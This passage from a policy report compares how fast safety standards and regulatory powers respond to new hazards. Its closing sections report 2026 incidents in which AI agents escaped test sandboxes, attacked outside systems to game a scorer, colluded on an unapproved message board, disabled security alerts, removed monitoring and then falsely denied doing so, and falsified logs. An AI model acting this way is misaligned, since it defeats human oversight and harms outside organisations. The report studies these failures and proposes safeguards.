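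The panel also kept autonomous cars and trucks in one standard. A separate group had begun work on trucks, but UL reports that the group's members found the differences between trucks and cars too small to justify a second document. UL merged the two groups and added trucks to the third edition. The robot committee, by contrast, has usually written a new standard for each new kind of machine.

UL 4600 could move quickly partly because it leaves the hardest decision, how safe is safe enough, to others. UL Standards & Engagement acknowledges that the standard contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and no acceptable level of risk. Phil Koopman, the engineer who led its development with UL, said in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*, "We're not standardizing the product." Two companies can both follow the standard and reach very different levels of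 safety. It also does not require a company to hire an outside assessor, so a weak safety argument may get through if its reviewers lack experience or want the product to go on sale.

### NIST's zero drafts for AI

NIST is trying to shorten the step before a standards body begins its formal work. In *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards group, says the institute is doing this because AI needs some standards as soon as possible and the process needs expertise from a much wider range of people. NIST collects suggestions, writes a thorough preliminary text, revises it after public comment and then offers it to a standards body.

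The institute cannot call a zero draft a standard. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) explains that agencies regularly issue their own voluntary guidelines, but that a formal standard requires consensus and approval by a recognised body. A zero draft therefore has no force by itself, and the body's members can change or reject it.

NIST launched the pilot in March 2025 and chose two topics from the suggestions it received. One is testing and evaluating AI systems, for which it has released a detailed outline, and the other is documenting AI models and datasets. The first full draft, on public-facing documentation, came out in July 2026, 16 months after the launch. NIST took comments until 16 September and said the next revision might be the final one. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) calls the draft the project's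 first document, so the pilot had not yet produced a standard by that summer.

Writing the first full draft was the slowest step in the last revisions of ISO 10218-1 and ISO 13482, so starting with a good text could save much of that time. But the pilot's first draft took more than a year, and no formal work has followed yet. If an ISO committee started a project with that draft in early 2027, the work could still run into 2030 under the 36-month limit.

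The order of topics also limits the benefit for safety. Documentation is a sensible place to start because companies already publish descriptions of their models and can compare formats. It helps buyers see what a developer tested, but it does not determine which tests an AI agent must pass. The outline on testing is more relevant to that question, but NIST has made less progress on it. Some experts doubt that any of these shortcuts is fast enough for AI.

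### Why some cases were fast

Engineers largely understood what caused hoverboard fires and airborne infection. UL could build on existing battery standards, and ASHRAE could build on its task force's guidance and decades of experience measuring airflow. Neither had to begin with a long research programme like the pain measurements for collaborative robots. A committee that already understands the mechanism and has a test can spend its time deciding where to set the limit.

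Each project also had one organisation in charge, which did not need agreement from dozens of countries. By contrast, Prather and Keller's plan for measuring a humanoid's balance depends on three standards bodies.

Government pressure helped in different ways. The White House gave ASHRAE a reason to start and a tight schedule. UL had already written its hoverboard outline when the CPSC sent its letter, so the threat of seizure mainly gave manufacturers a reason to comply. OSHA lists the voluntary robot standards as guidance, which puts much less pressure on committees to finish their work or on manufacturers to follow the standards.

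The faster process involved less review by people outside the organisation. UL wrote the first scooter requirements and also sold the tests for them. A manufacturer that disagreed had little chance to object before its shipments were at risk, and one that certified early faced revised requirements within a year. This was reasonable while scooters were setting homes on fire, especially since a consensus committee reviewed the text within months. It would be harder to justify for a rule that stayed in force for a decade without such a review.

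ASHRAE's short review also risked leaving out schools and small businesses, which have to pay for filters and fans but are less likely than equipment makers to have somebody ready to read a technical draft within a few weeks. ISO's quick routes create similar imbalances. A committee can approve a PAS even if nearly half its members object, and a workshop includes only those who can attend. An expiry date reduces the damage from a poor text only if somebody is working on a better one before the old one lapses.

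Robots that fall over meet one of the conditions for a fast standard, because the physics is simple, but there is no agreed test of balance or of a safe fall. ISO could issue a PAS that tells makers to keep people out of the area where a humanoid might land, since that needs little new research. It could not use a PAS to set a reliable limit for a fall onto a person, because that would need new measurements, as the contact limits for cobots did.

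## How regulators act when a standard falls short

A standards body's quick procedures help only if it chooses to use them, but regulators have their own legal tools. They can stop accepting a standard as evidence of safety, take a dangerous product off the market, write missing requirements themselves, or set conditions for a single new design.

### Objecting to a standard

The European Union's Standardisation Regulation of 2012 lets a member state or the European Parliament formally object to a standard. The objector must explain in detail why the standard does not fully satisfy the legal requirements it aims to cover. The Commission consults national experts and then decides whether to keep the standard's reference in the *Official Journal*, withdraw it, or restrict it so that certain clauses no longer give the presumption of conformity. A qualified majority of the member states can block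 the restriction or withdrawal of an existing reference. The Commission also informs the standards body and can ask it to revise the standard.

EN 474-1, the general safety standard for excavators and other earth-moving machines, lost part of its status in this way. One person had sent the European Parliament two petitions about fatal accidents in Germany, claiming that drivers could not see enough from their seats. According to *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2015/27* (2015), the European Commission and national representatives examined the standard and concluded that machines built to it did not give drivers sufficient visibility. From 28 January 2015, the clause on the driver's field of view no longer gave the presumption of conformity, but the rest of the standard kept its status.

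The manufacturers' association CECE (2016) stressed that this did not make the machines dangerous or illegal, and pointed out that no national authority had acted against any machine because of poor visibility. CECE was right about the law, but inspectors' inaction is weak evidence of safety when the standard they relied on was flawed.

A better standard took much longer. CEN published an improved version in 2018, but the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/1813* (2021) found that it still fell short on visibility. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2022/621* (2022) kept the restriction for hydraulic excavators. It also stated a separate restriction for quick couplers, which attach tools to the machine, because the standard did not require an active warning when an operator coupled a tool incorrectly. In October 2025, CECE (2025) reported that the CEN working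 group could not make progress on a further safety amendment, and blamed the revised European procedures.

The objection removed an unjustified legal benefit but did not tell manufacturers how much a driver must be able to see. An objection also does little about a hazard that a standard leaves out completely, because the presumption of conformity never covered that hazard. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) reports that the objection system is considered "too long, cumbersome and inefficient".

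### Taking a machine off the market

National authorities can also act against the machine itself, under the safeguard procedure in the European Union's Machinery Regulation. For example, if Swedish inspectors found that a warehouse humanoid falls on people when its battery runs out, they would evaluate the robot and, if it broke the rules, give the maker a deadline to correct it. If the maker did not, the inspectors would have to restrict or ban its sale, or have the maker withdraw or recall it.

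The Swedish authority then informs the Commission and the other member states, and says whether the robot breaks the legal requirements or the standard has shortcomings. They have three months to object. If nobody does, the measure counts as justified and all member states must restrict the robot. If somebody objects, the Commission decides whether the measure is justified. If it upholds the measure and the problem lies in the standard, it must start the objection procedure against the standard. An inspector's finding about one robot can therefore affect the rules for all similar robots.

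Another article of the Regulation covers a robot that meets every legal requirement and is still dangerous. A member state can order the maker to remove the risk or recall the robot, and the Commission then decides whether the order was justified. In urgent cases, its decision can apply immediately. This is the most useful EU power against an unforeseen hazard, because the authority does not have to show that anyone broke a rule. However, the authority can use it only after the robot is on sale and somebody has noticed the danger, perhaps because of an injury.

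### Requirements written by the Commission

The Commission can write its own technical requirements, called common specifications, when a standard is missing. Under the version of the Machinery Regulation in force in May 2026, it must first have asked the European standards bodies for a standard, and they must have refused, missed the deadline or delivered a text that does not comply with the request. Even then, the Commission can act only if no cited standard covers the legal requirement in question and it does not expect to cite one within a reasonable period.

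If these conditions are met, the Commission consults experts and other interested parties and puts its draft specification to a vote of the member states. Machines that follow the specification get the same presumption of conformity as machines that follow a cited standard. When the Commission later cites a standard on the same requirements, it must repeal its specification.

EU negotiators agreed on 9 June 2026 to loosen these rules. The recitals in the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026) still describe common specifications as an exceptional fallback, but would also allow them where existing standards are "insufficient". For a limited period, the Commission could act without first asking for a standard if Europe could not adopt international standards bodies' texts because those bodies did not cooperate. This condition refers to the copyright dispute that also put the citation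 of ISO 10218 in doubt. Kommerskollegium's *Common Specifications*, a policy brief from Sweden's National Board of Trade, reported that the Commission had received no standards based on ISO or IEC texts for citation since March 2024.

Kommerskollegium accepts common specifications only in well-defined exceptional cases, because it is unclear who would draft them and how open the process would be. Manufacturers have similar worries, and EGMF's *Position paper on Omnibus IV*, from the European makers of garden machinery, opposes an "urgency clause" that the Parliament proposed. The concern about expertise is justified, because the Commission has no equivalent of the robot working group and under the June text it is expected to hire outside parties to help with drafting. The text would require the Commission to publish information about these contractors, which helps outsiders spot conflicts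 of interest but doesn't replace the experience of people who build and use the machines.

### Changing the law by delegated act

A delegated act lets the Commission change part of a law without a new legislative procedure. The Machinery Regulation allows this for its two lists of higher-risk machinery and its list of safety components. Before adding a type of machine, the Commission must consider how severe the harm could be, how many people it could affect and whether they could avoid it. It must also look at accident data for at least the previous four years. A new kind of machine will not have this data, but the Commission can take other information into account. After the Commission adopts the act, Parliament and the Council have two months to object, and either can extend this period by another two months.

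A member state can start the process by reporting a concern, which the Commission must then assess immediately. The stricter list already includes machine-learning systems that perform safety functions and can change their own behaviour. Adding balancing robots to the list would require an independent assessor to examine each model, but it would not provide a method for measuring a safe fall.

Until July 2026, the European Commission could not use delegated acts to change the essential safety requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now obliges the Commission to add requirements for high-risk AI in machinery, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* notes that machinery standards on AI are not yet available. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards or common specifications adopted under the EU's AI Act where they exist.

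### The same tools in the AI Act

The AI Act contains versions of all these tools.

| Tool | What it changes for machinery | Version in the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Formal objection | The legal status of a standard | The same procedure applies to standards cited under the Act |
| Safeguard procedure | Whether a particular machine may stay on sale | A similar procedure, which also covers AI systems that follow the rules but still present a risk |
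| Common specifications | What a maker can follow when no standard exists | Available for high-risk systems and for general-purpose models |
| Delegated acts | The lists of higher-risk machinery and, since July 2026, the requirements for AI | Can change the list of high-risk uses and the computing threshold for general-purpose models with systemic risk, among other things |

The Commission does not appear to have used any of them under the AI Act by early December 2026. It has had little occasion to, because the Act's standards are late and the main duties for high-risk systems do not start until December 2027. Developers of general-purpose models can rely on a code of practice instead of standards, and since August 2026 the Commission has had a separate power to order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. As with machinery, this power applies to products already on the market, so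 it would not by itself stop a dangerous training run.

### Special conditions for a new aircraft

Aviation authorities can set requirements earlier, because an airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until an authority has certified its design. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies designs. If a design has a novel or unusual feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover, the FAA issues special conditions for it, normally after publishing a draft for comment. The conditions have the force of law but apply only to that design, so the FAA does not have to settle on a rule for all aircraft.

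The FAA can issue an airworthiness directive for aircraft already in service when it finds an unsafe condition that is likely to exist in other aircraft of the same design. A directive can require an inspection, a repair or a change in how crews fly the aircraft, and operators may not fly without complying. In an emergency, the FAA can skip the comment period and send the directive straight to the operators.

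### The Boeing 787 battery

Boeing chose lithium-ion batteries for the 787 to start its auxiliary power unit and provide backup power. These batteries store more energy for their weight than older types, but an overheated cell can start a chemical reaction that produces still more heat. This process, called thermal runaway, can spread from one cell to the next. The FAA's rules for aircraft batteries dealt with older chemistries, so it proposed special conditions in April 2007. It published the final version in October, less than six months later and years before airlines received their first 787 in 2011.

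The FAA had thought about the main dangers. Its nine conditions required Boeing, among other things, to:

- keep the cells at a safe temperature and pressure during charging and discharging, even after most failures of the charging system
- design the battery so that no self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature or pressure could occur
- prevent explosive or toxic gases from building up in the aircraft
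- protect the structure and essential systems from the heat of a short circuit in the battery or a single cell

The Air Line Pilots Association asked that the crew have a way to put out a battery fire. The FAA replied that other means of control, such as fireproof containment or shutting down equipment, were adequate.

Boeing then had to show that its design met the conditions. Its engineers concluded that only overcharging could make a battery catch fire, so they concentrated on preventing overcharging. They also tested a short circuit inside a cell, saw smoke but no fire, and found no sign that the heat would spread to other cells. Boeing estimated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours.

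On 7 January 2013, a battery caught fire in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at Boston airport. Nine days later, a battery failed on an All Nippon Airways flight, and the crew made an emergency landing in Takamatsu. With two failures in fewer than 100,000 flight hours across the whole fleet, batteries were failing at least 200 times as often as Boeing had estimated. On the day of the second failure, the FAA issued an emergency directive grounding the American 787s, the first time it had grounded an entire airliner type since 1979. Authorities in other countries also grounded their 787s.

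The 787s stayed on the ground for more than three months. In April, the FAA issued a second directive that allowed flights once airlines had installed a modified battery, although nobody had established what caused the cells to fail. Boeing put more insulation between the cells, changed the charger and enclosed the battery in a steel box with a pipe to carry gases out of the aircraft. The box was meant to protect the aircraft whatever made a cell fail. In January 2014, a cell in another Japan Airlines 787 overheated and vented, but the damage stayed inside the box.

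The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, published its report on the Boston fire in December 2014. It found that a short circuit inside one cell had led to thermal runaway, which spread to the other cells. It faulted Boeing for not designing for the worst effects of such a short circuit, and the FAA for not noticing this during certification.

The special conditions covered thermal runaway and even a short circuit in a single cell, but they did not specify a test that would have shown whether heat could spread through the battery as installed in the aircraft. The FAA accepted tests based on Boeing's assumptions. The clause on autonomous decisions in ISO 13482 also covers a hazard without specifying an adequate test for it.

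The industry standard came too late to help. RTCA, where industry and government experts write aviation standards, published its first one for these batteries, DO-311, in March 2008, five months after the special conditions. A revised edition, DO-311A, followed in December 2017, with a test in which engineers force cells into thermal runaway and check that the battery contains the effects. The FAA had grounded the aircraft nine days after the first fire, but an improved general standard took almost five years. Aviation needs both directives and general standards, because the designer of the next aircraft cannot learn from a directive about one battery how to test a different one.

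### The general duty in American workplaces

The American workplace regulator OSHA has much less control over new machines. Nobody needs its permission to sell or install an industrial robot. When no specific rule covers a hazard, its inspectors rely on the general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm.

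To win a contested case, OSHA has to show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. A voluntary standard can help OSHA prove two of these points. If R15.06 describes a danger and a safeguard, the employer will find it hard to argue that the industry did not know about the danger or could do nothing about it.

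But this makes the general duty weakest where a standard has a gap. Before the 2025 edition, an inspector who found a robot controller open to the internet could not cite a cybersecurity clause in R15.06, though they could still use other evidence, such as a warning from the robot's maker. The duty also falls on employers rather than manufacturers, so OSHA can use it to make one factory fix a robot but not to order a recall of the model.

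OSHA could write a binding rule on robots instead, but that is no quicker than going through a standards committee. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2012 that OSHA's standards had taken more than seven years on average to issue.

### Powers proposed for frontier AI

In late 2026, American proposals for frontier AI included some powers like the FAA's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, outlined legislation for the leading developers. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies and let the government block risky training. Developers would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

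The power to block training would go further than the EU's power to withdraw a model, because it would apply before the model exists. This matters if a model can cause harm while its developer is still training or testing it. The decision to block training would also be harder, since the government would have to judge a model that nobody has been able to examine.

A bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress would have given the government a narrower power. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Aviation law instead requires the manufacturer to show that its aircraft is safe before it can carry passengers. The difference matters most for a new hazard, because a government that has just learned of the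 danger will have little evidence to bring to court. The bill would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry gains control over its own regulation and uses it for its own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. The concern is reasonable, because a large company can pay for assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small one, and a company that helps to write a law can base it on what it already does. But the plan would also let the government stop Anthropic's own training runs, which would be an odd request if the aim were only to hold back rivals. Safety advocates complained instead that the October bill was weaker than the main bill already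 before Congress. Lawmakers could address both concerns by having people outside the companies decide which developers the law covers and what tests they have to pass.

The proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is short compared with the time aviation authorities take. The FAA needed more than five months to settle the conditions for one type of battery, and Boeing had years to test it. During the wait, evaluators could run tests they had already prepared, but would have little time to develop new ones for a danger they discovered in that period.

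## What AI agents have done and what the standards say

People who test AI agents for dangers now have real incidents to work from. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. In 2026, agents broke into other organisations' computers, turned off alerts meant for a security team, and worked together without permission. The main international AI standards are older than these incidents and were mostly written with simpler systems in mind.

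### Agents that broke out of their tests

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts. The agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study their behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up. About 700 of them joined the attack.

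The trouble began because some of the test's tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents given these tasks looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. The robot that killed a worker in Michigan in 1984 also kept running its program, but it could only repeat 27 fixed steps, whereas the agents worked out new steps and shared them.

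METR's count of the agents is more certain than its explanation of their motives. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and concentrated on one week of activity. They had to rely on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" for much of the reading, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. OpenAI's own technical report gives a similar explanation to METR's, describing the models' actions as an unintended by-product of trying to solve the test.

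Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and on 30 July reported three cases in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. In September, it described a fourth case, from January 2026, which the search had missed. The same outside firm had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. It had repeatedly interpreted signs of a real network as parts of a simulation, which gave it a reason to carry on.

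Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented these incidents. It is probably right, but many agents need internet access to do their work. In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which the testers had deliberately let it access. The institute reported this on 4 August, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

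Whether anyone predicted the break-ins depends on how specific a prediction has to be. Anthropic acknowledges that its testing "did not anticipate them", because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. But Anthropic also concludes that the break-ins were not a new kind of failure, since it had already described milder recklessness in earlier models.

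OpenAI had more specific warnings. Axios (2026) ran the headline "OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach". *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) notes that, by OpenAI's own account, agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May. The public first heard of the message board on 5 August, when OpenAI described it at a security conference (Fortune, 2026). Hammond and colleagues had listed collusion between agents as a risk in 2025, so a standards committee could have started on that hazard a year earlier.

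Measured from public disclosure, the revision lag for both hazards starts in summer 2026. The earliest known break-in happened in January, but nobody noticed it for about seven months. Evidence of an agent's misbehaviour can go unnoticed in a company's records until somebody searches them, whereas an injury to a factory worker is hard to overlook.

### Agents that weakened their monitoring

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had weakened the systems that monitored them (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026). On 3 October, an agent working on a repair disabled automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages while it searched old conversations as a reason to suppress the alerts. In the other case, which OpenAI discovered on 6 October, an agent migrating a program removed the program's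 monitoring to match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not done so.

Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, then read routine instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence, but it had no satisfying explanation yet. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not consider the incidents among its most severe. Loss of monitoring should still rank high on any list of hazards, because it makes every other failure harder to notice.

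Researchers had expected something like this. In December 2024, the evaluator Apollo Research published experiments in which models sometimes disabled an oversight mechanism that stood in the way of their goal. In July 2026, the newsletter thezvi called a model getting around its restrictions to finish a task "the most classic alignment failure of all." Still, it was surprising that the agents in the October cases needed only an ordinary instruction, which they read too broadly.

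The lag for weakened monitoring starts in December 2024 if it is counted from the researchers' demonstration, as it is for deliberate attacks on robots. OpenAI reported the problem in its own work almost two years later.

### Teams that check less than one agent

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, but developers mostly test each model alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, each single agent or team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient.

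Both goals could not be met. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, which gives a minimum average of:

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between missing patients and exceeding the budget. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The difference was about 35 points for two other recent models, but only 1 and 5 points for the two least capable ones. On another task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model, so a good result on one task does not show that a team is safe on another.

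Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Each agent concentrated on its own part, and fewer teams tested the finished program on patient data. When agents noticed a problem, they more often ignored it, explained it away or left it to others. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help. The best remedy combined a written safety specification with one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change any part of it.

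Shen and colleagues provided the first public evidence earlier in 2026, using the same kind of task. The problem was predictable in general terms, because psychologists have known since the 1960s that people in groups may each wait for someone else to act. The experiments were limited because all five models came from Anthropic and the researchers deliberately made the goals incompatible. Even so, a gap of 59 points is too large for a company to assume that a model that is safe on its own will also be safe in a team.

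A standard for agents needs to separate the model from the team of agents a company builds with it, as the two parts of ISO 10218 separate the robot from the complete application.

### What the standards bodies have written

Two international standards on AI come closest to a general safety standard. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages AI. The organisation must assess the risks of its AI systems, examine their possible effects on people and society, choose controls and check whether these work. An outside auditor can certify that it meets the requirements. ISO/IEC 23894, published in February 2023, gives advice on managing AI risks but sets no requirements. It lists sources of risk, such as a complex environment or a high level of automation, which an assessor can use to help identify risks.

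Neither is like a type-C standard for a robot. An inspector can measure whether a robot arm stays below 250 millimetres per second, but ISO/IEC 42001 sets no equivalent limit for an agent. It mostly sets out how a company should make decisions about risk and leaves the decisions to the company.

ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee responsible for both documents, first met in April 2018. By September 2025, it had 49 participating countries, more than 800 experts, 40 published documents and 61 active projects, according to its *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). But agents had a small place in its plans. One working group wanted to look at data management for agents within 12 months, and another hoped to identify possible projects on agents within 36 months. A series on testing AI systems was under way, but its part on systems that keep learning in use was at least five years off.

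ISO/IEC JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, met in São Paulo in May 2026. Its published highlights list groups on the metaverse and brain-inspired computer chips, but include nothing on agents (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026). The highlights leave out much of what subcommittees do, so SC 42 may still have started work on agents. JTC 1 also ran a survey on future standards from late June to late August, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the break-ins.

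Some of SC 42's other projects could help indirectly. One is ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for logging events in AI systems. The 2025 plan also names the reporting of AI incidents as a new area, and standards are needed there. After its agents took over a German wiki and used it to cheat in tests, OpenAI said the industry lacks clear standards for disclosing such behaviour, according to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*. The Decoder reports that METR has asked companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth.

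The European telecommunications standards body ETSI has gone further on security. Its standard EN 304 223, announced in January 2026 and based on a British government code of practice, sets baseline requirements for protecting AI systems. Several of these requirements suit agents well. Developers must keep development environments separate, operators must log what the system does, and the system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs for its function. However, most of the standard deals with protecting AI systems from attackers, and in the 2026 incidents the AI system was the attacker.

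In the United States, the standards institute NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three aims: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work together, and research on agents' security and identity. The first documents included a request for information on security, with responses due by 9 March, and a concept paper on how to identify agents and limit what they may do, with comments due by 2 April. NIST planned to hold listening sessions on barriers to adoption from April.

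The request for information covers many of the right subjects. Its topics include human supervision, access to other systems, testing, logging and responses to incidents, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). In August 2025, NIST had also proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to single agents and groups of agents. But a consultation places no duty on anyone, and NIST's most advanced draft for standards bodies, from July 2026, is about documentation.

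In July, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, was also setting up a focus group on keeping AI agents identifiable and under human control, Constantin (2026) reports in *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy*. The ITU uses focus groups to prepare a subject before formal standards work begins.

### Late standards and the AI Act

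The EU's AI Act is structured like its machinery law. It sets general requirements for high-risk AI systems, and companies that follow officially cited standards are presumed to meet those requirements. High-risk systems include those that employers use to select job applicants and those that control safety functions in products such as machines.

In May 2023, the European Commission asked CEN and its sister organisation for electrical standards, CENELEC, to write the standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed the deadline. Their joint committee had to cover ten subjects, including risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and cybersecurity. The first of the main drafts, prEN 18286 on quality management, went to public enquiry only in October 2025. The committee could not simply reuse ISO/IEC 42001, because that standard starts from an organisation's own objectives, whereas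 the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights.

In the same month, CEN and CENELEC decided to let the delayed standards skip the final vote if they passed the enquiry, hoping to have them ready by the end of 2026. The Commission would then still have to cite each standard.

The delay became a reason to postpone the law itself. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI in regulated products. Without standards, companies would have had to find their own ways to show that they met broadly worded requirements. In November 2025, the Commission proposed that the duties start once standards and other support were available, or by set dates at the latest. The final law uses only fixed dates. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) gives them as 2 December 2027 and 2 August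 2028, delays of 16 and 12 months. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of these duties would have begun.

A late robot standard has a smaller effect than a late AI standard, because the legal duties in the Machinery Directive apply in the meantime. When the standards for the AI Act were late, the legal duties were postponed too. The postponement is understandable, since small companies in particular would have struggled without agreed methods. But slow committee work can then delay protection for people who have no part in that work, such as job applicants.

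Even if the standards had been ready on time, they would have done little about the incidents of 2026. The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a system goes on the market. It does apply to tests in real-world conditions, but lawmakers had planned trials in mind, and a test that reaches the internet by mistake probably does not count. An agent that repairs a developer's own software is also not normally a high-risk system. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, which they can meet by following a code of practice.

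### Which hazards the documents cover

The table grades five sets of documents on their coverage of four hazards. "Named" means a document mentions the hazard or something close to it, and "general duty" means a broader requirement can include it. The grades for the European drafts are based on the legal requirements those drafts have to support. All the grades involve some judgment about how far a broad requirement extends.

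| Hazard | ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO/IEC 23894 | ETSI EN 304 223 | CEN-CENELEC drafts | NIST's initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents enter outside systems during tests | General duty | General advice | General duty | Absent | Named, as a question |
| Agents coordinate without permission | General duty | General advice | General duty | General duty, high-risk systems only | General question |
| Agents weaken their monitoring | General duty | General advice | General duty | General duty, high-risk systems only | General question |
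| Teams check less than one agent | General duty | General advice | Absent | General duty, high-risk systems only | Absent |

None of the documents names any of these hazards in a requirement. Their many general duties have the same weakness as the risk assessment in ISO 12100, because both depend on somebody thinking of the hazard. This is especially hard with AI. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, written for OpenAI, Sheahan (2026) acknowledges that some failures appear only in real-world use.

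### Weakened monitoring, document by document

OpenAI's October cases show how much the general duties would achieve in practice. Suppose a company wants to stop its coding agents from switching off alerts and consults the published documents.

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company has to assess its risks and consider a list of controls, which includes monitoring AI systems and recording events. If the company identifies the risk that an agent could disable alerts, it has to address that risk. Otherwise, it can set up monitoring, record events and pass its audit while the agent can still turn both off. ISO/IEC 23894 might prompt an assessor to ask what happens at a high level of automation, but it does not mention alerts.

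SC 42 is writing a logging standard that could help investigators find out what an agent changed. The standard covers common logging capabilities and a supporting information model (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, 2024). But logs are useful only if the agent cannot alter them. METR found small falsifications, mostly tests of a method, in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated from the Hugging Face incident.

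ETSI's rule on permissions is the most useful. An agent that repairs software rarely needs the right to silence the security team, so a company that applied the rule strictly could have prevented the case of 3 October. The rule might not have prevented the other case, because the monitoring was part of the program the agent had to migrate, and permission to change the program included permission to remove the monitoring. NIST's work on identity has the same limit, because knowing which agent made a change does not show whether the change was acceptable.

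A specific clause could close this gap by requiring companies to run the monitoring outside any system the agent can change, and to let only named people alter it. An inspector could check this in an afternoon by looking at who and what has access. ISO gave similar advice on the remote maintenance of machines in 2018, recommending controls that nobody can bypass through software.

Limiting what the agent can reach protects the monitoring better than testing whether the agent leaves it alone. As with a servant robot's decisions, 3,000 trials without a mistake rule out only error rates above about one in 1,000. A company's agents could still fail 1,000 times in a million such tasks.

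Independent monitoring could still miss incidents. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on its incident records, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's written reasoning led it to conclude that the network was simulated. A good clause would also have to require monitoring of an agent's actions, whatever reasons the agent gives for them.

### Years for a document, weeks for a model

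Anthropic's September assessment also shows how quickly models change. The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. By September, Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 had followed, and then Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, for a total of at least five models in about eight months.

SC 42 develops standards more slowly than developers release models. Most of the projects that ISO's committees proposed in July 2026 have a planned duration of 36 months (ISO, 2026). At its recent pace, Anthropic alone would release about 22 models in that time. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the problem, because many releases are small improvements and a sound requirement can outlast several of them.

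Some of SC 42's projects have needed more time than planned. In October 2024, the committee supported a nine-month extension for a document that classifies AI methods and capabilities, moving its publication to April 2027, though the United Kingdom objected. Filip (2024), in *WG 3 (Trustworthiness) Opening Plenary Report*, lists two other projects whose schedules were to be extended to 36 months, one from 24 months and the other from 18. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 (2024) allowed 36 months even for an amendment to its framework for machine-learning systems, with publication due in October 2026.

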